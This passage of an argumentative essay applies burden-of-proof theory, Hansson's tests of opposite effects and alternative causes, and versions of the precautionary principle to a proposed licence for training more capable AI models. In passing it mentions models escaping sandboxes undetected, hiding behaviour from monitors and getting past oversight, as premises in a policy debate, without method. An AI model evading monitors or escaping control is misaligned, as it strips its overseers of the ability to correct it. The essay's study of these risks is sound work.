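Someone who recommends the licence, such as a campaigner calling on a government to adopt it, must answer all these questions and also show that it ought to be adopted. That includes explaining why it should be chosen over tighter limits on internet access. A researcher who only proposes the licence as one of several options doesn't have to make that comparison, and could acknowledge that it would work only if someone found a way to judge cases for control.

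Godden and Wells let the people deliberating decide what counts as a satisfactory answer. This works for friends choosing a restaurant, because they all want dinner. It works less well in the licence dispute, because a group that already opposes the licence may refuse to be satisfied. Godden and Wells's four questions are still useful there for identifying proposals that could not work even if the danger is real.

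### Good reasons on both sides

Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, objects to the idea that a burden passes back and forth. He compares Walton's presumptive arguments, which the other side must rebut or accept, to a switch that can only be on or off. But people deciding what to do argue about proposals, which, unlike claims, can't be true or false. There are normally good reasons on both sides, and a good reason remains good even when someone finds a better one against it.

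Kock's main example is the debate over whether European countries should adopt the euro. One argument for it was that travellers would no longer have to change money. This was true, relevant and impossible to rebut, yet few people would have adopted the euro for that reason alone. It also mattered more to frequent business travellers than to people in rural inland areas who rarely went abroad. In Britain, some people thought that the pound's value as a national symbol outweighed the economic arguments, while others did not care about the symbolism. Kock considers such differences legitimate, and doubts that any theory could determine how much weight voters should give each reason.

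Kock also thinks that the on-off model makes public debate worse. If accepting an opponent's argument meant accepting the opponent's proposal, politicians would have to deny every argument from the other side, and he observes that they often do. The public then learns less about how strong the arguments are. People who argue about AI can do the same. An opponent of the licence may dismiss all evidence of weakening oversight, and a supporter may deny that delay has any downside, even though each could admit the other's point and still hold their position.

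Kock is right that a burden of proof can't settle how long a cure should be delayed to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Walton partly allows for this by comparing rival proposals and counting benefits, though he doesn't say whose weights to use. But burdens still matter for factual premises, which Kock accepts can be true or false. For example, whether models can escape a sandbox undetected does not depend on anyone's values. Legislators also need to know what happens if they cannot agree on a proposal.

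### Having evidence and giving it

Some of the confusion about burdens of proof comes from using one term for two obligations. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, separate them. Someone with an attitudinal burden must have enough evidence for what they believe or do. Someone with a dialectical burden must present evidence to others in a discussion. A person can have either burden without the other. For example, an astronomer who believes that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles needs good grounds for that belief, but need not repeat them every time the subject comes up.

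Whether both sides of an argument bear an equal burden of evidence depends on the argument's purpose. Aijaz and colleagues argue that the burden is always equal when people only want to know what is true. They should believe a claim in proportion to the evidence, and anything that makes the claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. So someone who is certain that a stronger model would escape control needs just as much evidence as someone who is certain that it would not, and neither should be certain if the evidence is thin.

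When people decide how to act, the burden of proof can be heavier for one option than for another. In one of their examples, a man needs a ladder to clean gutters. He should have good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he needs no evidence that it is unsafe to stay on the ground, because a fall would be much worse than uncleaned gutters. By contrast, a driver at a fork in the road has no reason to demand better evidence for going left than for going right. Supporters of the licence think that training a stronger model is like climbing the ladder. Opponents can reply that not training one is also dangerous if people are waiting for cures.

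The burden of presenting evidence is often unequal even when everyone only wants the truth, because time is short and people need to search efficiently. Aijaz and colleagues describe three common situations. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should say why. If someone says that the Crimean War was faked, they should give evidence before others spend time on the claim. And if one person already has the evidence, they can usually share it faster than others can find it, so it makes sense to ask taxpayers, rather than the tax authority, to document their income.

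These rules of thumb can change with the aim of the discussion. A man once told the pianist Edward Steuermann that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did so himself, and the man accused him of lying. Aijaz and colleagues think that onlookers could take Steuermann's word for it, since he is an authority on his own playing. But if he and the man wanted to reach agreement, Steuermann would have to offer some evidence, which would be easy if there was a piano nearby. A developer is likewise an authority on its own models, and its word may satisfy its customers. An outside body that doubts the developer would need evidence, which the developer would find much harder to provide than Steuermann would.

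A critic can ask a developer for evidence without claiming to know that the model is dangerous. The developer has the test results, so it should present them even if the danger turns out to be small. But withholding them would not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Rules for placing the burden

People who argue about AI rarely do this kind of analysis and usually appeal to a simple rule instead, such as "whoever makes a claim must prove it". The table shows five of these rules and where each puts the burden of proof for frontier AI.

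| The burden falls on whoever ... | Reason for the rule | Where it puts the burden for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| asserts something | Others should not have to disprove every claim | On critics who say a model will escape control, and on developers who say it will not | People can avoid the burden by turning a claim into a question |
| changes the status quo | Change has costs, and existing arrangements have at least been tried | On the supporter of the licence if the status quo is continued building; on developers if it is the absence of a stronger model | Each side can choose the description that suits it |
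| creates the risk | People should not impose danger on others without good reason | On developers for loss of control; on the supporter for harm caused by delay | The sides disagree about whether delay counts as creating a risk |
| profits | Self-interest distorts judgement, and those who gain can afford the work | On developers and their investors | Bias is not evidence of danger, and patients and the public may also gain |
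| holds the information | Sharing evidence is quicker than searching for it | On developers for their methods and test results | Nobody yet has evidence about how an untrained model will behave |

The most familiar rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it, but this can't settle the question of the licence as a whole because both sides assert things. The rule also has exceptions. For example, someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct does not normally have to prove it. Each side in the AI dispute tends to think its own view is the obvious one, so each expects the other to argue its case first.

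The main reason for the rule about profit comes from the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), who argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI cannot judge its dangers impartially. He compares them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. This is a good reason to have someone else judge a developer's case, as the licence would, but a weaker reason to reject the case, since a biased person can still be right. Yampolskiy also notes that governments and activists may spread misinformation to steer the debate, so their motives deserve scrutiny too.

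The rules about risk, profit and information mostly place the burden on developers, but they support different duties. It is fair to ask a developer that holds test results to disclose them, but disclosure is a much lighter duty than proving that people can control the next model. None of the five rules sets a standard of proof, so two people could agree that developers have the burden but disagree about whether to require a preponderance of the evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

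### What counts as the status quo

The rule that protects existing arrangements goes back at least to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook on rhetoric. He held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, just as people are presumed innocent and presumed to have a right to what they possess. Godden and Walton stress that he meant such positions are already in place and stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against them, not that they are probably correct.

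Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but they can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so the restriction's defenders must show that it prevents a greater evil. Until legislators adopt the licence, both presumptions favour its opponents, because it would be both a change and a restriction. Once it is law, the presumption against change protects it, but the presumption against restrictions still counts against it. Whately relied on common sense to decide which presumption is stronger, and Godden and Walton consider this a serious weakness.

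It is also unclear what the status quo is for AI. One description is that developers are legally free to train stronger models and keep doing so, which the licence would change. Another is that no AI model more capable than today's best exists, which training one would change. Both descriptions are accurate, so pointing to the status quo does not show who has the burden of proof.

Whately's examples favour the opponent because they mostly concern social arrangements such as property and institutions. But the reason for being careful with change also applies to new technology, especially if the change might be irreversible. Walton's treatment of the insurance case suggests a better way to argue, which is to treat the harm from change as one bad consequence among others. Each side can then say what harm the other's change would do, and neither gains by calling its own position the status quo.

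People may also prefer the status quo for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect this bias, developed for debates about enhancing human intelligence. Under the test, someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing something would be bad is implying that its present level is about the best there could be. Very few of the possible levels are likely to be better than those on either side, so it would be surprising if the present one were. The burden of proof therefore moves to the person who defends it. In the example from LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, someone who opposes longer lives should either want shorter ones or have strong reasons to think that the current length is ideal.

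The test applies to both sides of the licence dispute. The supporter thinks that raising the capability of the best AI models without further checks would be dangerous, and can be asked whether it would be better to lower it by withdrawing today's best models. A supporter who says no has to explain why the limit should be exactly the level that technology happens to have reached. The opponent rejects stricter checks before training, and can be asked whether weaker checks than the present ones would be better. An opponent who says yes passes the test, but this shows only that they are not attached to the present level of checks, and their argument may still be wrong for other reasons.

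The supporter can reply, fairly convincingly, that people have used and tested today's models but don't know how stronger ones will behave, so the danger may come from increasing capability rather than from reaching a particular level. The licence also allows developers to go further once the outside body accepts their case, so it does not imply that today's level is ideal, as a permanent ban on anything stronger might seem to.

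Bostrom and Ord say that people can often meet the challenge, so not wanting a change in either direction does not prove bias. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked a way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. In the licence dispute, the test is useful because it makes each side give a reason for the level it wants to keep.

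## Arguments from mere possibility and the test of opposite effects

When neither side of a dispute can point to past cases, both tend to argue from what could happen. A critic can answer with Walton's question about opposite consequences, but it does not specify how plausible or important those consequences must be to defeat the original argument. Hansson proposed two more exact tests.

They apply to what he calls mere possibility arguments, which support or oppose an action only because of what it can lead to. These take two forms:

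- Negative: A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so people should not do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B, and B should happen, so people should do A.

"A stronger model can escape control, so nobody should train one" has the negative form, and "A stronger model can find cures, so developers should train one" has the positive form. Neither meets Walton's premise that the result will plausibly follow, because "can" means only that the result is possible.

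### When a possibility is reason enough

Some mere possibility arguments are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still heed the warning. He loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and no benefit from pulling the trigger could compare with the possible harm.

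Hansson contrasts this with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the organ that needs them, on the grounds that the devices might be severely toxic and doctors might discover this only after many years of use. He finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Supporters of the licence tend to compare a training run to the pistol, while opponents compare it to the drug carrier. The pistol comparison works only if people would lose little by waiting.

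When someone challenges a claim that something can happen, the speaker may try to give a probability instead. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker answers that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking. A supporter of the licence has no such figure for permanent loss of control.

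Hansson wants people to test arguments from mere possibility because almost any action is open to one. Almost anything a person does could start a social conflict that ends in war, but so could doing nothing. He would leave war out of the decision unless there is a reason to think it more credible under one option than another. One way to spot such arguments is to check whether they apply equally to other technologies. The worry that terrorists might find an unforeseen use for a technology applies to nearly every new device, while the worry that a technology might recognise that people are monitoring it and hide what it is doing applies to few things besides advanced AI.

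He warns that people may consider only the possibilities someone has already mentioned, or may pick those that suit the view they already hold. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that a biased selection is most likely when rich or passionate interest groups are active on only one side. The licence dispute has such groups on both sides, but a legislator who listens to only one of them will still hear a one-sided list of possibilities.

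### The two tests, line by line

Hansson calls his first test the test of alternative effects, though "test of opposite effects" describes it better. To defeat a negative argument, a critic has to find another possible effect of the same action, B′, and establish two clauses:

1. Plausibility: if people do A, B′ is no less plausible than B.
2. Urgency: bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
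3. Conclusion: people should do A.

To defeat a positive argument, the critic looks for a bad effect that is at least as plausible as the good one and at least as urgent to prevent, and concludes that people should not do A. A critic can also answer an argument against A by pointing to a possible good effect. For example, if someone opposes nanotechnology because it could lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, a critic could answer that it might also lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again.

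The plausibility clause holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if people cannot tell which is more plausible. Without the second condition, people would have to estimate probabilities after all. The clause prevents them from offsetting one possibility with another when they have evidence that one is more likely.

The conclusion in the third line is often too strong. Hansson notes that if the two effects are equally urgent, the critic has only cancelled the argument against A and has not shown that people should do A. Someone who answers a possible disaster from training a stronger model with an equally plausible and important benefit has therefore only removed one reason against training it, and the decision then depends on other considerations.

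Each reply can prompt another. Critics of nanotechnology feared that armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots. Hansson suggests replying that such robots could also gather intelligence, which might prevent wars if each side knew more about the other. The critics could respond that terrorists might use the robots too, and the defenders could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not say who wins, but the exchange exposes both sides' unstated assumptions about questions such as whether better weapons make war more likely.

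The test of alternative causes concerns what might happen if people do not act. A critic can defeat a negative argument as follows:

1. Plausibility: if people do not do A, B′ is no less plausible than B would be if they did.
2. Urgency: preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
3. Conclusion: people should do A.

If B′ is the same result as B, the critic doesn't need the urgency clause. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't. Hansson replies that this is equally true of any useful new technology, including whichever one was funded instead.

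To test an argument that a technology could bring some benefit, a critic looks for a benefit that is no less plausible without the technology and at least as urgent. Supporters of nanotechnology said it could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew whether it was more likely to do so than biotechnology. Hansson concludes that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do this, cheap desalination is at best a reason to support research in general. The promise that a stronger AI model will cure a disease has the same weakness unless someone can explain why other research would not find the cure as soon.

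### From two tests to five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure for judging future technologies:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the tests of opposite effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
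5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a course of action that people could defend later.

Scientific investigation comes before the tests because two possibilities that seem equally plausible may no longer seem so once someone investigates them. Investigation ended the fear of polywater. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a more specific account of an AI catastrophe needs separate explanations of the initial failure, how it spreads, why a protective barrier fails, and why people cannot recover. AISI's sandbox tests help explain how a barrier could fail, but not why people would be unable to recover.

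Hansson gives three marks of a serious possibility: it is novel, it has no limit in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems that are in balance. Permanent loss of control over AI has all three, since it has never happened, could affect everyone from then on, and could disrupt economies and infrastructure whose parts depend on one another. A delayed cure is a more familiar kind of harm, and the delay ends when the cure arrives, though too late for some patients. The three marks are a reason to examine loss of control closely instead of dismissing it along with other conceivable events, but they do not make it more likely.

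In hypothetical retrospection, people imagine looking back on their decision from each future it might lead to, and ask whether they could defend it given what they knew at the time. After a loss of control, legislators who had rejected the licence would find their decision hard to defend if they had ignored AISI's warnings about weakening oversight. Legislators who had adopted it with no time limit on reviews would struggle to justify that to the families of patients who died while the outside body examined a harmless model. A licence with prompt reviews, which lapses unless legislators renew it, would be easier to defend in either future.

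### AI that could cause or prevent a pandemic

A stronger model could help someone cause a pandemic, but it could also help researchers prevent one. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) similarly pairs the possibility that a very powerful AI could cure cancer with the possibility that it could create a horrific virus and decide to spread it. As mere possibilities, the two pandemic claims roughly cancel out, because both depend on similar knowledge of biology and preventing a pandemic is as urgent as not causing one of the same size.

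The plausibility clause decides this case, because people can collect evidence on it. An attacker would need materials, laboratory skill and the wish to kill vast numbers of people, but might need to succeed only once. Defenders have to detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it and get it to people in time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that harm generally requires less precision than safety, much as hitting a dartboard is easier than hitting its bullseye. On the other hand, better defences would also work against natural pandemics, which can happen without an attacker.

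The evidence so far doesn't settle which effect is more plausible. In 2025 the companies could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, which gives the fear some support but does not confirm it. An opponent of the licence could answer with evidence of the same quality, such as a trial in which a model helped a team develop a vaccine faster, which would be a stronger answer than the mere possibility that a model could help.

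The test of alternative causes also applies, because someone could start a pandemic with help from an existing model or without any AI. These alternatives defeat the argument against a stronger model only if a pandemic is at least as plausible without it. Testers would therefore need to measure how much more a novice could do with the stronger model than with existing ones.

The two effects are also easier to separate than the original argument implies. A developer could keep much of the benefit and reduce the danger by training the model but giving only vetted researchers access to its most dangerous biological abilities. The fear of a pandemic would then be mainly an argument against open access, and would be a reason not to train the model only to the extent that someone could steal it or get around its safeguards.

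### A halt that could help a less careful rival

Stopping all training beyond today's best models could prevent a loss of control. It could also let a less careful developer whom the halt does not cover take the lead and lose control. The licence could have either effect for as long as it held developers back.

If the opponent fears that the rival will lose control, the urgency clause is satisfied automatically, because both sides want to prevent the same disaster. The outcome then depends on the plausibility clause. The opponent can also apply a test of alternative causes, arguing that a loss of control is no less plausible if careful developers stop training than if they continue.

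But some opponents fear only that a rival will make more money or gain prestige. The urgency clause then favours the supporter, because a company's loss of its lead is reversible, unlike a permanent loss of human control. A hostile state gaining lasting military dominance would be much worse, and an opponent who fears this should say so and explain how a lead in AI would produce it.

The rival's loss of control is as plausible as the one the halt is meant to prevent only if some developer is outside the rule, close enough to catch up, willing to continue and less careful than those who stopped. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports the assumption that some developer would be willing to continue. It calls what a developer gives up for safety a "safety tax" and argues that more developers will refuse to accept the tax as it rises. For example, building only AI as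 weak as that of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but many developers would build stronger systems anyway because they are so useful. The licence would impose a smaller tax, but the tax would rise the longer reviews took.

Competition also supports the case for a halt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of "racing to the precipice", the concern that competitive pressure could lead to unsafe AI development. Without a halt, developers who are careful now might cut their precautions to keep up, so an opponent of the halt cannot assume they will stay careful. The rival-developer argument is therefore strong against a halt by a single company but weak against one that covers every developer near the lead. Its strength against a national licence is somewhere in between, depending on how far ahead that country's developers are and whether other countries adopt similar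 rules.

A halt could also lead to a larger jump in capabilities when it ended, because better chips and methods might accumulate while nobody was training stronger models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that some safety techniques may fail when capabilities increase suddenly. The outside body could reduce this danger by approving only modest increases at a time, if it had a good enough measure of capability.

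Precautions can also be hard to reverse. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, researchers voluntarily postponed some further experiments. They resumed them in 1975, after participants at a February conference agreed on safeguards. Hansson thinks the pause was right, but complains that some activists were still describing genetic modification as a largely unknown danger 44 years later. In the early 1980s, countries around the world imposed lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, yet many countries still had one when he wrote in 2020.

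The researchers in the DNA case lifted their own moratorium within months and only the public suspicion lasted, so the case is only partly a warning against halts. The blood donation rules are a closer parallel to a law on AI, because officials had to decide to relax a measure that the public associated with safety. An expiry date would help, because the law would lapse unless someone made the case for keeping it.

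### Safety work and the climb to Armageddon

Most people assume that safety work can only help. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it could instead let AI grow more powerful before it fails, and so make the failure worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would only break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up. For AI, the argument has four premises:

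1. Certain failure: AI will suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Comparison: people should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they work on safety than if they do not.
4. Common decency: people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

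Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people should not work on AI safety. Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to give up a premise. They do not object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

In Hansson's terms, the positive argument is that safety work can avert disaster, and the opposite effect is a later and larger disaster. The larger disaster meets the urgency clause, so the result of the test depends on the plausibility clause, and that depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. If failure is certain, safety work cannot avert it, so a larger disaster must be the more plausible effect. Otherwise, safety work may succeed, and people have to compare its chance of success with its chance of making things worse.

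Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject certain failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. This is a demanding condition. If safety work made the first failure 100 times as deadly, it would have to cut the chance of that failure from certainty to below 1 in 100 to reduce the expected deaths. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep this up, for three reasons:

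- Bottlenecking: every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches.
- Perfection barrier: each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: even if AI strengthened safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance would vary by chance, and one bad period could be enough for disaster.

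*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) supports the point about bottlenecks. It draws on three technological disasters to argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, which makes failure more credible but not certain.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses four ways humanity might survive AI. In two of them, something stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in another, people succeed in giving powerful AI human values. The paper raises challenges to these hopes, but Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that it has not substantiated its claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. As long as that question is open, the premise that failure is certain is too strong.

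A common premise is that a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk, records three speakers who argue that the damage a system can do grows with its capability. People who favour mitigation reject the premise because they hope to limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it.

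They add that mitigation may spread out the possible dates of failure, which matters if damage grows ever faster. If damage equals the square of the year, for instance, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. Equal chances of a failure in year 1 and year 9 have the same average date, but the average damage is (1 + 81) / 2 = 41 units. They concede that a measure can both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea.

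Holists accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but deny that people should judge the work by that failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues describe holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. The example instead counts against the premise about things getting worse, because saving the village improves the overall outcome even though the first attack kills more people.

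They reply that nobody can be certain that the later AI disasters would happen. If the village were destroyed, the town might protect itself, and a small AI disaster might likewise prompt people to prevent a large one. AI that seems safe could also attract more funding and so bring a catastrophe sooner. These replies are reasonable, but they also weaken the original argument. If people can learn enough from one disaster to prevent the next, they may be able to learn enough from tests and near misses to prevent the first.

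In a GreaterWrong discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one commenter suggested that the argument assumes its conclusion. Another objected that the comparison with the climber does not fit the central safety measure people are calling for, which is a halt. This second objection is sound, because persuading the climber to come down is also a safety measure and does not help her climb higher. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument.

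The licence is harder to classify. When the outside body refuses an application, it keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the argument supports refusal. When it approves one, it may act like the chalk, since each successful review gives developers and the public more confidence to continue. A supporter of licensing who accepts the argument should therefore want a body that is prepared to refuse applications and worry about one that approves almost all of them.

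### Where the tests stop working

The tests are least useful when one side fears something irreversible. Suppose one side warns that AI could cause a permanent loss of human control, and an opponent replies that it could cure cancer. The cure would save many lives, but getting it sooner may be less urgent than preventing a permanent loss. If so, the opponent's reply fails the urgency clause, however plausible the cure is. People who think that present patients have a stronger claim than future generations may judge the urgency differently, and the tests cannot settle that disagreement.

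The opponent could avoid the problem by choosing a larger benefit, such as the possibility that the stronger model would prevent a different catastrophe that would kill everyone. The supporter could then suggest that the model might cause yet another. Opposite possibilities are as easy to invent as the original ones. Because ignorance is enough to satisfy the plausibility clause, the less people know, the easier it is to cancel an argument. A warning could therefore fail the test until someone studies the danger. The remedy is to require the same level of detail for both possibilities. If a supporter can explain how a model would get past its monitors and spread, an opponent should explain how a stronger model would prevent the other catastrophe.

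When one side has real evidence, the other cannot offset it with a mere possibility. For example, saying that AI might some day make monitoring easier would not be enough to answer AISI's sandbox results. But this applies only to the claim that the evidence supports. The supporter's claim that people could never regain control is still a mere possibility, and opponents may answer it with possibilities of their own.

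### From "if" to "then"

Some critics think such possibilities receive too much attention. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complains that people who discuss future technology often begin with an "if" and continue as though it had already come true, which he calls "foreshortening the conditional". It is legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to consider whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it is a sleight of hand to conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. One of his examples, about AI, is the claim that if machines come to act more independently, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

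Both sides of the licence dispute can make this mistake. A supporter might first claim that no later law could help if a model escaped for good, then call every training run a gamble with human survival. An opponent might first claim that AI could find cures, then say that each month of delay kills the patients those cures would have saved. Both start with something that could happen and then argue as if it will, without giving any evidence for the change.

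Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures when present developments need attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a similar complaint about AI, the "Distraction Argument". But Nordmann allows for warnings that direct attention to the present. He gives the example of a warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues, because the obvious next step is to ask whether the trend will continue and whether people can stop it. AISI's warning about oversight is similar because it starts from measured changes in existing models. Predictions about what a superintelligent AI would do to humanity are closer to the speculation he had in mind.

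The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the question of whether a discussion is speculative is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance when developing new technology, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, even if it is neither current nor likely. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

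Roache has the better argument about attention. Legislators have to decide on the licence before anyone trains the models it concerns, so they cannot wait until the problem is no longer speculative. But Nordmann's complaint about dropping the "if" is still valid. Legislators can spend a lot of time on an unlikely disaster and still call it unlikely, and they must call it unlikely to compare it fairly with the harm a halt might cause.

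## The precautionary principle

Hansson's tests give little guidance when one side fears a permanent loss and nobody can say how likely it is. Many people then appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before scientists have settled whether it will happen. The idea comes from German environmental policy of the 1970s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Governments later wrote it into treaties on the sea, the climate and biotechnology, but they never agreed on one wording. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) reports that the philosopher Per Sandin had collected 19 formulations by 1999.

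### Three variables and four versions

Formulations of the precautionary principle differ in how grave the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it people need, and how they should respond. Each can be put in the form "if an activity may cause harm as grave as H, and the evidence is at least as good as E, people should do R". A rule that calls for research whenever there is serious reason to fear human extinction is easy to accept, but a rule that bans any activity with a conceivable risk to anyone's health would ban nearly everything. People call both rules the precautionary principle, and someone who has argued only for the research may then argue as if they had justified the ban.

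Four documents show how versions of the precautionary principle vary in strictness. The most widely quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how European institutions should apply it. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up at a 1998 conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network, is stricter. The strictest version is in the *World Charter for Nature*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982.

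| Document | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects on health or the environment | An identified danger that scientists have evaluated as fully as they can | Take proportionate measures, if any |
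| SEHN, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect still unproven | Take precautions, and give the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Possible adverse effects on nature | Nobody fully understands the effects | Do not proceed |

Applied to AI, the Rio wording would only stop legislators from rejecting the licence merely because nobody has proved that stronger models would escape control. They could still reject it because it would cost too much or would not work, so an opponent of the licence can accept this version of the principle and still oppose the licence. European ministers who met at Bergen in 1990 had used almost the same sentence without the word "cost-effective". By adding it, the Rio negotiators left governments more room to refuse.

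The Commission's version permits action and sets conditions on it. Measures should be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike, and be consistent with those in similar fields, and they should not aim for zero risk. Officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as scientists learn more. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. Officials may also decide to fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

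The licence would meet some of these conditions more easily than others. It might not treat comparable cases alike if it covered new training runs but not other ways of making a model more capable, such as refining it after its initial training. Proportionality would require legislators to ask whether tighter limits on internet access during training would protect people equally well. The Commission also gives public health more weight than economic considerations, which helps the supporter answer a developer worried about profits but not a patient waiting for a cure.

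The Commission holds that a precautionary measure should stay in place as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept, rather than for a fixed period. An expiry date would guard against precautions that outlive their purpose, but it fits this condition only if legislators review the evidence before letting the measure lapse.

Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to prove its case, much as the licence requires. But the statement sets no standard of proof and does not require the harm to be serious. Read literally, it would also place a burden on the developer of a spelling checker. Its signatories also wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action. Walton thinks that neither side of a deliberation should start with the heavier burden, so he would reject the Wingspread rule as a rule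 for the debate, though legislators could still choose it as the outcome.

The World Charter's rule is stricter than the licence. A developer could satisfy an outside body and get a licence without fully understanding its model, but the Charter's rule would bar it from training the model until it fully understood it. Nobody fully understands today's models, so the rule would have prevented their training too.

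According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), the usual view among experts is that the principle does not by itself require a ban, a reversed burden of proof or any other particular measure, though many people equate it with the reversed burden. In the European Union, consumers and their associations must usually show that a product is dangerous, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's summary of the Commission's policy. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because their makers need approval before selling them. For other products, the Commission would let officials reverse the burden case by case, but not as a general rule.

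Drug approval is therefore a natural template for the licence, but the two differ in what can be tested before approval. The Commission notes that lawmakers may exceptionally authorise an unapproved substance for testing. A drug company can make a compound and try it on a few volunteers before asking for permission to sell it. Under the licence, a developer would have to make its case before the model exists, so it would have no model to test. Permission to train in small steps, with tests after each, would make the two systems more alike.

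### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a version that is nearly as strict as the Charter's but applies to far fewer cases. They argue that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes it has the burden of proof. They reserve this rule for ruin, meaning a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as a gambler losing an entire fortune or a species dying out.

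Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that repeating a small risk of ruin enough times makes ruin almost certain. Someone who takes such a risk and survives will find it just as reasonable to take it again. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance each time, the chance of ruin is about 63% over 1,000 exposures and more than 99% over 5,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

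Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit, so weighing harms against benefits becomes pointless.

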